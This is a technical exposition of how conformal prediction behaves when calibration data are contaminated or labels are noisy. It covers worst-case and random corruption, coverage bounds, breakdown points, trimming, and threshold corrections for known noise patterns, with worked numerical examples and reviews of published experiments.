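Suppose five of the 99 calibration points are corrupted and all five have very low scores. The threshold, the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, is then the 85th smallest clean score. This is true whether the corrupted points were chosen at random or by an attacker, but the remaining clean scores differ between the two cases.

If the overwritten positions are random, the other 94 scores are an ordinary sample of clean scores. A clean test score is equally likely to fall into any of the 95 gaps around them, and 85 of those gaps lie below the threshold, so coverage is 85/95, or 89.5%. An attacker would instead overwrite the five highest scores, which would lower coverage to 85%.

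Most of the damage from a chosen replacement comes from deleting a high score, and random replacement does not target high scores. An attacker who chooses the points therefore does about ten times as much damage as random replacement at a 90% target, and the gap widens for stricter targets. With 999 calibration points and a 99% target, replacing five random points with low scores reduces coverage from 99% to 98.995%, while replacing five chosen points reduces it to 98.5%.

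A loss of half a percentage point is also small compared with the random variation in coverage between calibration sets. With five random bad points among 99, realised coverage follows a Beta(85, 10) distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The loss from 5% contamination would exceed one standard deviation only with more than 3,000 calibration points.

Choosing which scores to replace helps an attacker much less when the aim is to inflate the prediction sets. Replacing five random scores with very high ones makes the threshold the 90th smallest of the 94 remaining clean scores, which gives 94.7% coverage. Replacing the five lowest scores instead gives 95%.

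### The additive bound

The 85% figure has its own general bound. Let G be the distribution of the calibration scores, and suppose that its total variation distance from the clean distribution is at most ε. The share of clean scores below any threshold is then at least the share under G minus ε. If the calibration points are independent draws, the share under G averages at least 1 − alpha, so

clean coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − ε.

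In the worst case, the top 5% of the clean distribution moves to the bottom, as happened when the attacker moved the five highest of the 99 scores. Huber contamination cannot do this, because it keeps a fraction 1 − ε of every part of the clean distribution, including the upper tail.

To compensate for the additive loss, the user subtracts ε from alpha. With 99 points, alpha = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the adjusted alpha is 0.05 and the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which is also the threshold the rank shift gives for five altered points.

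The general theorem of Barber and colleagues also covers dependent data, but it gives a weaker result for independent points. Swapping a calibration point with the test point changes two positions, so the distance can be nearly twice as large, and the guaranteed coverage for ε = 5% is only about 80%.

The additive bound is more useful than the multiplicative one when the corruption removes part of the clean distribution altogether. For the clinic that records every patient as healthy, the Huber share is 1, so the multiplicative bound guarantees nothing. But only 5% of the records are wrong, so the additive bound guarantees 85% coverage.

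### Weighting records by how far the user trusts them

Some users know which records come from a less reliable source but not which of those records are wrong. Barber and colleagues let them give each calibration point a weight between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score at which the cumulative weight, counted from the lowest score, reaches a share 1 − alpha of the total, which includes a weight of 1 for the test point. In the bound on the miss rate, the weighted average of the contamination shares replaces ε.

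Suppose half of the records come from a trusted laboratory and half from a contractor whose records are wrong up to 20% of the time. With equal weights, the average contamination is at most 10% and the miss rate is at most 11.1%. If the contractor's records get a weight of 0.25, the average contamination falls to at most 4% and the limit on the miss rate to 10.4%. The threshold also becomes noisier, because fewer records effectively determine it.

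The weights must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. A user who gives low weight to the records with the highest scores loses the guarantee, for the same reason that discarding those records can lower coverage.

### What a robust quantile can and cannot do

Conformal prediction already uses a robust statistic. Its threshold is a quantile, which depends on how many outliers lie above it but not on how far above it they are.

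The number of outliers still matters. Zhang and colleagues work out exactly how far contamination can move the threshold when the calibration set is so large that sampling error disappears. If alpha is below 1/2 and ε is below alpha, the threshold can lie anywhere between the clean quantiles at levels

(1 − alpha − ε)/(1 − ε) and (1 − alpha)/(1 − ε).

The low end occurs when every contaminated point has a score of zero, and the high end when every contaminated point scores above the upper quantile. For the absolute residual score, the interval length is twice the threshold. The table applies these formulas to standard normal clean errors with a 90% target.

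| Contamination share ε | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Lowest clean coverage | Highest clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 90% | 90% |
| 2% | 3.27 | 3.48 | 89.8% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 3.24 | 3.88 | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 9% | 3.20 | 5.09 | 89.0% | 98.9% |
| 9.9% | 3.19 | 6.52 | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 3.19 | Infinite | 88.9% | 100% |

Contamination can lengthen the intervals much more than it can shorten them. At 5% contamination, they can become up to 18% longer or up to 1.5% shorter. The possible shortening is smaller because clean scores are denser below the threshold and because low outliers shift the quantile level only a ninth as much as high outliers do.

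The size of the error depends on the density of clean scores near the threshold. High outliers shift the quantile level by ε(1 − alpha)/(1 − ε), and the threshold has to travel further to make up that shift where scores are sparse. In general, it moves by at most

ε(1 − alpha)/((1 − ε) × density),

where the density is the lowest value for clean scores between the two quantiles above. In the normal example at 5%, this gives a limit of 0.78 on the extra interval length, against a true worst case of 0.59.

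More data does not remove this bias. Zhang and colleagues' finite-sample bound on the calibration error has a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and a contamination term that stays constant. At 5% contamination and 95% confidence, the contamination term is larger once there are more than about 1,000 calibration points.

A better estimator can't remove the bias either, unless it has more information. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the total variation distance between two clean distributions is at most ε/(1 − ε), each can be contaminated so that the resulting mixtures are identical. They use this result for training data, but it also applies to calibration scores. If two clean distributions with different thresholds produce the same contaminated distribution, any method must give the same answer for both and be wrong for at least one.

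The range of possible clean thresholds is easy to compute from the contaminated distribution. With a 90% target and 5% contamination, the true threshold could be as low as the 85.5% quantile of the observed scores, if all the bad points are at the top, or as high as the 90.5% quantile, if they are all at the bottom. A value in the middle might be a more accurate estimate of the threshold, but guaranteed coverage requires the top of the range, which is the quantile at level 1 − α(1 − ε), the same correction as before. Narrowing the range requires more information about Q, such as the known pattern of label errors that Clarkson and colleagues use in classification.

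### Where the threshold breaks down

An attacker who chooses which data points to alter can make the threshold infinite by altering a fraction close to alpha. Zhang and colleagues prove that under Huber contamination the breakdown point is exactly alpha when clean scores have no upper limit.

As with the rank shift, protecting coverage lowers the breakdown point. When alpha is corrected to alpha(1 − ε), the threshold can become infinite once ε reaches alpha/(1 + alpha), which is 9.1% for a 90% target. Subtracting ε from alpha instead lowers the breakdown point to alpha/2, or 5%. In the normal example with 5% assumed contamination, the multiplicative correction gives an interval of length 3.34 on clean data and at most 3.97 under contamination. The additive correction gives 3.92 on clean data, and outliers can make the interval infinite.

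With a finite calibration set, the threshold can break down at a lower contamination rate, because the number of contaminated points varies. With 1,670 calibration points and a 90% target, 167 very high scores are enough to break it. At 9% contamination, a calibration set contains 150 contaminated points on average, but about 8% of sets contain 167 or more.

### The minimax lower bound

A minimax lower bound gives an error that no procedure in a stated class can avoid in its worst case. Zhang and colleagues prove one for interval length, with contamination in both the training data and the calibration data. Up to constant factors, the length differs from its ideal value by at least

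L(1/√m + δ) + (1/√n + ε)/density

with some fixed positive probability. Here m is the number of training points, δ is the share of them that is contaminated, and L measures how hard it is to locate the centre of the outcomes. The terms in n and ε match the upper bound, so for this class the analysis cannot give a better rate.

The class is narrow, since the inputs carry no information and each outcome is an unknown constant plus noise from a known distribution. The procedure can use any estimate of the constant within a fixed range, but it must then use the absolute residual score and the standard split conformal threshold. The theorem therefore does not rule out a better way of choosing the threshold from the calibration scores. The argument from identical mixtures does rule this out, but only for worst-case contamination.

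The noise also has to be asymmetric. With symmetric noise, moving the centre slightly to the right raises the residuals on one side and lowers them on the other by about the same amount, so the interval length hardly changes. The training term would then be smaller than the bound requires.

Zhang and colleagues state the result as a probability because the average error would be infinite. For any ε > 0, there is a tiny chance that every calibration point comes from Q. If Q's scores are high enough, this makes the average error arbitrarily large.

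### Experiments with known contamination

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with five inputs, 5,000 training points, 5,000 calibration points and a 90% target, averaging over 20 repetitions. They contaminated the data with copies of one point whose outcome was −80, far outside the normal range. The intervals lengthened steadily with the share of bad points when only the training data was contaminated. When only the calibration data was contaminated, they changed little at first and then lengthened steeply as the share approached 10%. This steep rise began slightly before 10% when the number of bad points was random, but not when an exact number of points was replaced.

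They tested the coverage correction on its worst case, contamination with very low scores. Without a correction, the intervals shrank and clean coverage fell. With alpha(1 − ε), average coverage stayed between 89.7% and 90.4% at every contamination level from 0 to 95%, for three score functions. At 95%, the adjusted alpha is 0.005 and the threshold is the 4,976th smallest of 5,000 scores. Only about 250 of those scores are clean, but knowing the share of bad points was enough to choose the right threshold among them. The additive correction gave wider intervals throughout and infinite ones at 10% contamination.

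On four real datasets, the correction worked less exactly.

| Dataset | Calibration points | Test points | Range of average clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1,670 | 836 | 91.6% to 93.4% |
| California Housing | 8,256 | 4,128 | 88.8% to 89.9% |
| CPU Small | 3,276 | 1,639 | 88.6% to 90.8% |
| YearPredictionMSD | 5,000 | 10,000 | 88.7% to 89.7% |

Some of these averages are below the 90% minimum that the theorem guarantees. The likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues used the same test set in all 20 repetitions, so averaging does not remove the error due to that particular sample. For Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, the test set has 836 points, which alone gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. For YearPredictionMSD, the test songs come from a separate file and may differ from the calibration songs.

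The real-data experiments also measured interval length under less extreme contamination, such as shifted outcomes, noisier outcomes, heavy-tailed errors, and changed inputs with uneven noise. On Abalone, intervals generally grew with both the share of contaminated points and their severity, and in several settings they grew sharply when the share was near 10%. Below that share, they were mostly much shorter than when contaminated points had a score of 200. Shifted outcomes caused the largest increase in every dataset. The exact worst case is therefore a safe limit on the damage from ordinary errors, but it predicts that damage poorly.

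### Bounds that depend on the contaminating data

The worst-case bounds hold for any Q, while Clarkson and colleagues derive bounds that depend on how much Q differs from the clean distribution. Let F₁ and F₂ be the shares of scores from the clean distribution and from Q, respectively, that are at or below a given value. Clean coverage is at least 1 − alpha minus ε times the average of F₂ − F₁ at the threshold, and at most 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1) plus ε times the average of F₁ − F₂ there.

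For a given ε, contamination affects coverage only through the gap between the shares of contaminated and clean points that score below the threshold. Coverage falls if the contaminated share is larger and rises if it is smaller. A user who doesn't know where the threshold lies can replace the gap with its largest value at any point, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance d. The coverage loss is then at most ε × d, which is never worse than the additive bound.

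This bound beats the multiplicative bound when d is below alpha/(1 − ε), or about 0.105 for a 90% target and 5% contamination. Clarkson and colleagues give the crossover as alpha/(1 − alpha), but the algebra gives 1 − ε in the denominator. In practice, the multiplicative bound is usually the better guide, because contamination that matters tends to look quite different from clean data and users seldom know d.

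If contaminated scores tend to be higher than clean ones across the whole range, coverage is at least 1 − alpha. Clarkson and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression in which 20% of the errors are contaminated and the clean errors have a standard deviation of 1. In their simulations, average coverage rose above 90% once the contaminated errors were more spread out than the clean ones. For a large sample and a perfect model, the mixture formula gives clean coverage of 87.5% if the contaminated errors are all zero and 98.2% if their standard deviation is 3. In the second case, the intervals are about 44% longer than those calibrated on clean data.

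The paper also states a stricter condition that would guarantee coverage below the target. F₂ would have to exceed F₁ by at least 1/(ε(n + 1)) at every possible score. No pair of distributions meets this condition, because both shares approach 1 at high scores and the gap between them disappears. Clarkson and colleagues treat the condition as a sign that conformal prediction has some built-in robustness to large outliers, since coverage holds at any level of such contamination. But once ε exceeds alpha, coverage can hold only because the intervals have become uselessly long.

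For the size of the prediction sets, they bound the change in the average threshold by ε × C × W. W is the Wasserstein distance between clean and contaminated scores, roughly how far one set of scores must move on average to match the other. C is the peak of the Beta density that describes the threshold's position. It rises from about 13.7 with 99 calibration points to about 42 with 999, because the distribution becomes narrower.

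Zhang and colleagues criticise this bound because W has no upper limit, so one distant outlier source makes the bound useless, and because C grows in proportion to √n, so the bound gets worse with more data. In the normal example with 5% of the scores at 10, the bound allows the threshold to rise by 6.3 with 99 calibration points and by 19 with 999. The actual rise in a large sample is 0.29.

The growth with n is a weakness, but the dependence on W is partly unavoidable because Clarkson and colleagues bound the average threshold over all calibration sets. The bound of Zhang and colleagues holds with high probability, so it can exclude rare events. With 99 points and 5% contamination, nearly 3% of calibration sets contain ten or more contaminated points, which is enough to put the threshold on an outlier. If the outliers score 1,000, those sets alone raise the average threshold by more than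 25.

### When trimming helps

Trimming means discarding suspicious calibration points before computing the threshold. Discarding the five highest of 99 scores lowers the threshold to the 86th smallest, as a deletion attack does, and discarding the five lowest raises it to the 91st. Trimming by score therefore amounts to choosing a different rank, and whether it helps depends on where the corrupted points are among the scores.

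| Points discarded | Coverage if no points are bad | Coverage if five random points have very low scores | Coverage if five random points have very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Five highest | 86% | 85.3% | 90.5% |
| Five lowest | 91% | 90.5% | 95.8% |

Trimming the highest scores removes the excess coverage and shortens the intervals if those scores belong to the bad points. If the data are clean or the bad points have low scores, trimming lowers coverage by about 4 percentage points, far more than the half point that the contamination itself could remove. If an attacker has already replaced the five highest scores with low ones, trimming lowers coverage further, from 85% to 81%.

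Discarding the lowest scores protects coverage in every column and, like the alpha(1 − ε) correction, gives the 91st smallest score as the threshold. The discarded examples are the ones the model predicts best, because records that fit too well pose the greatest risk of low coverage.

A fixed cutoff can be a good compromise when the user knows from other evidence how large genuine errors can be. The user discards any point that scores above the cutoff, so the threshold cannot exceed it, even if more than 10% of the data are outliers. If a share s of clean scores lies above the cutoff, the coverage loss on clean data is about (1 − alpha) × s. For normal errors and a cutoff of three standard deviations, s is 0.27% and the loss is about a quarter of a percentage point. For heavy-tailed errors from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, s is 1.4% and coverage falls from 90% to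 about 88.8%. The cutoff should not come from the standard deviation of the suspect data, because outliers inflate it and may then fall below the cutoff.

Users can also discard points for reasons unrelated to the score. If one thermometer was faulty for a week, removing that week's readings leaves a fair sample, as long as the week's weather was not unusually hard to predict. A filter that removes odd-looking inputs, such as blurred photographs, is safe if the user applies the same filter to new inputs and claims no coverage for those it rejects. If the user filters only the calibration set, the remaining photographs are easier than the new ones, and the threshold is too low.

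When only a few records can be checked, the safest approach is to inspect the highest-scoring points and remove only those that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a supervisor checks the ten highest of the 99 scores. If five are false records, removing them lowers coverage from 94.7% to 90.5%. If all ten are genuine, coverage doesn't change. When the bad points fell at random positions, removing confirmed errors never weakens the bound on the miss rate, because every clean point stays in the list. When an attacker chose the positions, the supervisor should restore the original record if it still exists, because deleting the corrupted one would make the loss of a genuine high score permanent.

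## Why random label noise usually makes sets larger

Contaminated records from an unknown source can move the threshold up or down, but random label noise usually raises it, because a wrong label chosen without regard to the model tends to fit the input badly. The prediction sets are then larger and contain the true label more often than the user asked for. Einbinder and colleagues made this argument in their 2022 preprint and extended it in the 2024 journal version.

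### The argument

By the rank argument, sets calibrated on noisy labels contain the noisy label of a new input at least 90% of the time. The journal version adds the same condition as for outliers, that noisy scores tend to be higher than clean ones across the whole range. The true label's score is then at least as likely as the noisy label's to fall below any threshold the noisy data produce, so the sets also contain the true label at least 90% of the time. For a given alpha, the condition matters only at the values the threshold can take, and *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) cites a version that holds for every alpha up to some limit.

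A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. On correctly labelled inputs, the true and recorded labels are the same, so any difference in coverage comes from the mislabelled ones:

clean coverage − coverage of recorded labels = error rate × (A − B).

Here A is the share of mislabelled inputs whose prediction sets contain the true label, and B is the share whose sets contain the wrong recorded label. If 5% of labels are wrong and the sets cover 90% of recorded labels, clean coverage must lie between 85% and 95%. It is above 90% whenever A is greater than B.

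### Classification

Einbinder and colleagues call noise dispersive if it flattens the distribution of the label given the input, making the label harder to predict. For K classes, they require that the noise move no label's probability further from 1/K and keep the labels in the same order from most to least likely. They also require each prediction set to consist of the most likely labels. Both the simple probability score and adaptive prediction sets (APS) meet this last requirement if the model ranks the labels correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong.

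Suppose the true probabilities for a photograph are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog, and the noise replaces 30% of labels with a random one of the three. The probabilities of the recorded labels are then 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17. The set {cat} contains the true label 70% of the time and the recorded one 59% of the time. For {cat, fox}, the figures are 90% and 83%. This kind of noise moves probability from the most likely labels to the others, so every set of top-ranked labels contains the true label at least as often as the recorded one.

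For uniform noise with rate ε, the size of the effect depends only on the average set size S. A random label falls in the set with probability S/K on average, so with a large calibration set and a 90% target,

clean coverage = (0.9 − ε × S/K)/(1 − ε).

Under uniform label noise, coverage of the true labels falls below 90% only if the average set contains more than 90% of all classes. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the same condition, which for 100 classes means an average of more than 90 labels per set. A model that ranks the labels badly can therefore still over-cover, as long as its average set is smaller than that.

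With 5% wrong labels and sets that average two labels, the formula gives clean coverage of 94.1%. This fits the ten-class simulation by Einbinder and colleagues, in which uniform flips raised clean coverage to about 94% for an oracle classifier that knows the exact probabilities. A neural network followed a similar trend.

Clarkson and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels in two simulated five-class problems and trained four kinds of model on each. Clean coverage ranged from 95.1%, where the sets averaged 3.5 labels, to 98.9%, where they averaged 2.7. The formula gives 95.0% and 99.0% for these two cases.

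Sets of 2.7 labels out of five are large, but a better model would hardly have made them smaller. Noise makes 16% of the recorded labels wrong, but the sets may miss only 10% of all recorded labels. Even a classifier that is always right would need an average of 2.5 labels per set to include enough of the wrong ones. With 100 classes, it would need 50. As with outliers, set size rises steeply once the share of bad records exceeds alpha.

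The effect is smaller with few classes. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) adds label noise to census data from California. At a 20% noise level, ordinary APS reaches 93.1% coverage with an average of 1.54 labels per set. If there are two classes, a random label is right half the time and the formula gives 93.2%.

### Noise that depends on the class

Clarkson and colleagues give a condition for noise that treats classes differently: among inputs whose true class is i, label i must score at or below any given threshold at least as often as each other label does. The noise may follow any pattern between classes, but it must depend on the input only through its true class. The mislabelled cats are then a random sample of all cats, so their sets contain "cat" at least as often as whichever wrong label the annotator recorded, and A is at least as large as B.

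Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, reach the same condition for a method that gives each class its own threshold. They call the change in coverage the inflation factor and stress that it can be negative. For a class such as "cat", this factor is the share of real cats that score at or below the threshold minus the share of records labelled "cat" that do. They also note that it is unclear how a user could check the condition in practice.

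A user can estimate the difference between coverage of the true labels and coverage of the recorded labels by having a random sample of labels rechecked. Suppose a supervisor rechecks 500 recorded labels that the user did not calibrate on and finds 25 errors. If the prediction sets for those 25 inputs contain the true label 22 times and the wrong recorded label 5 times, coverage of the true labels is higher by about 17/500, or 3.4 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the supervisor is right, but it assumes nothing about how the errors arose.

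### Regression

For numerical outcomes, Einbinder and colleagues assume that the recorded value is the true value plus an independent error that is symmetric around zero. They also assume that the true outcomes for a given input have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that the prediction interval contains its median. Under these assumptions, clean coverage is at least 90%.

At each end of the interval, noise moves some outcomes out and others in. Because the interval contains the peak, outcomes are more common just inside each end than just outside it, so more leave than enter. The interval therefore contains the recorded value less often than the true one.

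Suppose the model is perfect and the true outcomes vary around its predictions with a standard deviation of 1. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes the intervals 12% longer and raises coverage of the true outcomes from 90% to 93.4%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the intervals 41% longer and raises coverage to 98%. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) presents a method meant to remove this extra length by estimating the threshold that clean data would have given.

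The 2022 preprint proved separate results for particular scores. The journal version covers any score and allows the noise to depend on the input. For example, a sensor may be less accurate in cold weather, as long as its errors stay symmetric.

The journal version's appendix also drops the assumption about the shape of the outcome distribution. It requires only that outcomes be at least as common inside each end of the interval as at the same distance outside, and it states the result for any noise with a mean of zero. But the proof relies on the noise being symmetric, and a mean of zero is not enough. Suppose true temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 0.1 too low 99% of the time and 9.9 too high otherwise, so its average error is zero. The interval from −0.1 to 0.9 meets the condition on its ends and contains 99% of the readings, but it contains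 only 90% of the true temperatures.

Einbinder and colleagues tested several kinds of noise on simulated data, with 8,000 training points, 2,000 calibration points and 5,000 clean test points. They used conformalized quantile regression, which estimates lower and upper limits for each input and scores an outcome by how far it lies outside them. Coverage was above 90% with symmetric noise, including heavy-tailed noise, and with skewed noise that had a mean of zero.

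Coverage fell below 90% when the errors were always positive, because the model learned to predict values that were too high. Positive errors no longer caused under-coverage when the model was trained on clean data and only the calibration data was noisy.

Noise that pulled each outcome towards the average, by a random amount of up to half the distance, lowered coverage whether the training data was clean or noisy. Such noise makes the outcomes look easier to predict than they are. For example, if outcomes follow a normal distribution and the recorded ones are all 10% closer to the mean, an interval around the mean that should cover 90% of outcomes covers about 86% of the true ones.

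The shape of the true distribution also matters. Einbinder and colleagues simulated outcomes with two sharp peaks, so that an interval could leave one out. Even normal noise then made the intervals miss too many true values, because it can move outcomes from a peak just outside the interval into it.

### When a common class absorbs a rare one

The clearest failure in classification comes from noise that relabels the rarest class as the most common one. In the simulation by Einbinder and colleagues, this noise lowered coverage of the clean labels below the target for both the oracle and the neural network.

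This noise can make the wrong label more likely than the true one, so it is not dispersive. Suppose a rare class makes up 8% of the data, and five of those eight percentage points are mislabeled as the common class. For an input from the rare class, a model that has learned the recorded labels perfectly gives the true label a probability of 0.375 and the wrong one 0.625. The sets then contain the wrong label more often than the true one, so A is smaller than B.

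How much coverage falls depends on the score. With the simple probability score and a threshold of 0.5, the set contains only the wrong label, and clean coverage drops by the full 5 points, to 85%. If the model outputs the exact probabilities of the recorded labels, the APS threshold is 0.9, so the true label enters the set 73% of the time and clean coverage is 88.7%. APS also lost less coverage than the simple score in the simulation. APS is more robust here because it keeps adding labels when the model's predictions are uncertain, while the simple score excludes every label below a fixed probability.

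The training data matters as much as the score. A model trained on clean labels would usually rank the rare class first on inputs from that class, and the same errors in the calibration data would then raise coverage. Giving each class its own threshold also protects the rare class. If errors only change the rare label to other labels, and do not otherwise depend on the input, the records that still carry the rare label are all correctly labeled and are a representative sample of the class. But there may be too few of them for a finite threshold.

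When labels were corrupted according to the oracle's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes one class for another, coverage rose about as much as under uniform noise. Swapping only the most easily confused pair of classes lowered the neural network's coverage to about 89%. Deliberately chosen label flips lowered it to about 85%, the largest drop that 5% wrong labels can cause.

### No guarantee without assumptions

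Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for any noise that changes how common the labels are, some score loses coverage. They construct a score that gives 0 to every label the noise has made more common and 1 to the rest.

Suppose 14% of patients are ill, and annotators record more than a third of them as healthy, so that 91% of the records say "healthy". The score is 0 for "healthy" and 1 for "ill", whatever the patient's symptoms. With a large, correctly labelled calibration set, only 86% of the scores are 0, so the threshold is 1. Every set then contains both labels, and coverage is 100%. With the noisy labels, the threshold is 0, every set contains only "healthy", and coverage is 86%.

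This score is useless for prediction, but a model trained on data with few ill patients can come close to it. The noise also does damage only if it pushes the share of low scores past 90%. If 89% of the records were labeled "healthy", the threshold would still be 1.

The two versions of the paper draw different conclusions from this. The preprint, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, concludes that corrections are unnecessary except for pathological data or noise. The journal version has a more neutral title and claims conservative coverage only when the noise is dispersive. For other noise of known size, both versions suggest the total variation correction but mistakenly add it to alpha instead of subtracting it.

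### Labels from people

Human errors are rarely uniform, because people tend to confuse things that look alike. Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on 2,000 photographs using one annotator's label for each, about 5% of which were wrong, and tested on the other 8,000, treating the majority label as the truth. Clean coverage with APS was about 93%, against 90% with clean calibration labels, and the sets were larger.

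If the sets averaged fewer than two labels, uniform errors at the same rate would have given coverage between 94% and 95%. The 3-point rise means that, on the mislabelled photographs, the sets contained the true label about 60 percentage points more often than the annotator's label. The annotators' errors were therefore more plausible to the model than random ones, but they still raised coverage.

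Later studies of photographs had similar results. Sesia and colleagues found standard conformal prediction too conservative on CIFAR-10H. Clarkson and colleagues found considerable over-coverage on CIFAR-10N, whose labels come from paid online workers. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) describes a method for correcting the labels before calibration. On CIFAR-10H, this method made the prediction sets smaller at every calibration size tested, while coverage stayed above 90%.

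The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. Einbinder and colleagues predicted the average rating that about 200 people gave a photograph, but calibrated on the average of only ten ratings. The intervals were wider and covered the 200-person average more than 90% of the time. They also asked nine annotators to list the objects in 117 images. On average, the annotators missed 1.25 objects per image and listed 0.5 that were absent. A method that limits the share of missed objects still met its target when calibrated on these lists.

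These results don't cover the case in which the recorded labels vary less than the true ones. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) simulates three overlapping classes, where the same input can belong to more than one class, and calibrates on majority votes. Coverage of the votes is on target, but coverage of the true labels is significantly lower. Majority voting removes real uncertainty along with random mistakes. If 60% of patients with a certain scan have flu and 40% have bronchitis, a panel that votes on each scan records flu every time. A model that predicts flu then appears to be always right, so the threshold falls and the sets leave out bronchitis.

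The direction of the effect on CIFAR-10H therefore depends on which labels the user wants to cover. Calibrating on a single annotator's labels and testing on the majority labels gives too much coverage, while the reverse would give too little, by up to 5 points.

### Errors that depend on the input

The guarantees for class-dependent noise assume that errors are equally likely on all inputs of a class. *Estimating the Conformal Prediction Threshold from Noisy Labels* (Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya, 2025) makes the same assumption and describes input-dependent noise as the more general case. The assumption probably often fails, since annotators make more mistakes on blurred or unusual photographs. The cats they label as dogs are then the ones that look most like dogs, and the model may make the same mistake.

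Label noise can depend on the input without lowering coverage. The conditions of Einbinder and colleagues apply to each input separately, so the noise can be heavy on blurred photographs and light on sharp ones, as long as it flattens the label probabilities for each photograph and keeps their order. Coverage falls when the wrong labels tend to be ones the model also scores highly. This could happen when annotators accept a language model's suggestions, or when the model was trained on the mistakes of the same annotators who label the calibration set.

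*Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) tests a strong version of this on CIFAR-10C, a collection of degraded photographs. One experiment replaced labels with random ones, and another changed them by a fixed rule, which a model can learn. Under the fixed rule, every existing method usable in practice had coverage below the target, except one that produced overly cautious sets. The 93% on CIFAR-10H is therefore good evidence for clear photographs of everyday objects, on which people mostly agree, but weak evidence for tasks where annotators and models find the same cases hard.

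## Correcting the threshold for a known pattern of label noise

Random label errors usually push the threshold up and make prediction sets too large. A user who knows how often each kind of error occurs can estimate, from the noisy data alone, the threshold that clean labels would have given, without knowing which labels are wrong.

### Uniform noise

Under uniform noise with rate ε, a randomly drawn label falls in a prediction set with probability S/K, where S is the average set size and K the number of classes. At any candidate threshold, therefore,

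noisy coverage = (1 − ε) × clean coverage + ε × S/K,

where noisy coverage is the probability that a set contains the recorded label. Rearranging gives

clean coverage = (noisy coverage − ε × S/K)/(1 − ε).

The user can estimate both unknown quantities on the right-hand side from the calibration set. The estimate of noisy coverage is the fraction of recorded labels that score at or below the candidate threshold. To estimate S, the user builds prediction sets for the calibration inputs, which requires no labels.

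Suppose there are ten classes and ε is 0.1. The standard threshold covers 90% of recorded labels, and the sets contain 1.5 labels on average. Clean coverage is then (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.15)/0.9, or about 98%. To bring it down to 90%, the user tries lower thresholds, which also make the sets smaller. With plausible set sizes for a fairly accurate classifier, the search might look like this:

| Recorded labels covered | Average set size | Estimated clean coverage |
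|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 98.3% |
| 86% | 1.2 | 94.2% |
| 82% | 1.0 | 90.0% |

With 99 calibration points, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to about the 82nd.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, call this procedure noise-aware conformal prediction and prove bounds on the threshold. It is at least the quantile of the recorded scores at level (1 − alpha)(1 − ε)/(1 − ε/K), and at most the quantile at level 1 − alpha(1 − ε). In the example, these levels are 81.8% and 91%. The upper bound is the same as the correction for Huber contamination, which has to allow for wrong labels that always land in the prediction sets. Knowing that the wrong labels are random lets the user lower the threshold by eight ranks, whereas an unknown source of errors would require raising it by one.

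The estimate of clean coverage is the difference between two quantities that both rise with the threshold, so in a finite sample it can fall as the threshold increases. Penso and colleagues therefore check a grid of candidate thresholds and take the largest one that solves the equation. They found that when there were several solutions, the choice among them made little difference.

Dividing by 1 − ε also magnifies sampling error. With 99 noisy labels and an ε of 0.1, the realised clean coverage has a standard deviation of a little over 4 percentage points, compared with 3 for clean labels.

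### Noise that differs between classes

Annotators often confuse some classes more than others. The correction then uses the transition matrix T, whose rows correspond to true labels and whose columns correspond to recorded labels.

For each candidate threshold, the user builds a second K × K table, N, from the calibration set. The entry in row a and column b is the share of all calibration points that have recorded label b and include label a in their prediction set. The diagonal entries of C, the same table built from the true labels, sum to the clean coverage. Noise spreads the points in each column of C across the columns in the proportions given by T, so N = C × T. If T has an inverse, the user can compute C = N × T⁻¹ and sum its diagonal entries to get the clean coverage. This step assumes that errors depend on the input only through its true class, because otherwise the mislabelled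 points could have different prediction sets from the rest of their class.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and annotators record half of the ill patients as healthy but make no other errors. At some threshold, the sets contain "healthy" for 870 of the 900 healthy patients and 90 of the ill ones, and "ill" for 30 of the ill ones. Clean coverage is (870 + 30)/1,000, or 90%. If the mislabeled patients are typical of the ill, the sets contain the recorded label for 870 healthy patients, 45 of the 50 ill patients recorded as healthy, and 15 of the 50 recorded as ill. The user therefore measures coverage of 930/1,000, or 93%.

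Applying the inverse matrix doubles the count of covered "ill" records, because each stands for another ill patient recorded as healthy. It also subtracts the 45 misrecorded patients whose sets contain the wrong label. This gives 915 + 2 × 15 − 45 = 900, the correct number covered. The corrected threshold is higher than the standard one here, because the standard method would have lowered the threshold until the sets covered only 90% of recorded labels.

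The inverse of T also magnifies sampling errors. If annotators missed 90% of ill patients, each "ill" record would count ten times. If they recorded every patient as healthy, T would have no inverse, and no calculation could recover the clean coverage.

The matrix formula reduces to the earlier one for uniform noise. Sesia et al. and Clarkson et al. derive the same threshold from the reverse matrix, which gives the probability of each true label given the recorded one. Their version also requires knowing how common each class is among the true labels. The three methods differ mainly in how they allow for sampling error.

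### A threshold for each class

Sesia and colleagues mainly aim for 90% coverage within every class, so they give each class its own threshold. They estimate each class's inflation factor, the gap between its clean and noisy coverage. For "cat", with uniform noise and equally common classes, it is

ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − 1/K) × (share of recorded cats − average share of records with other labels),

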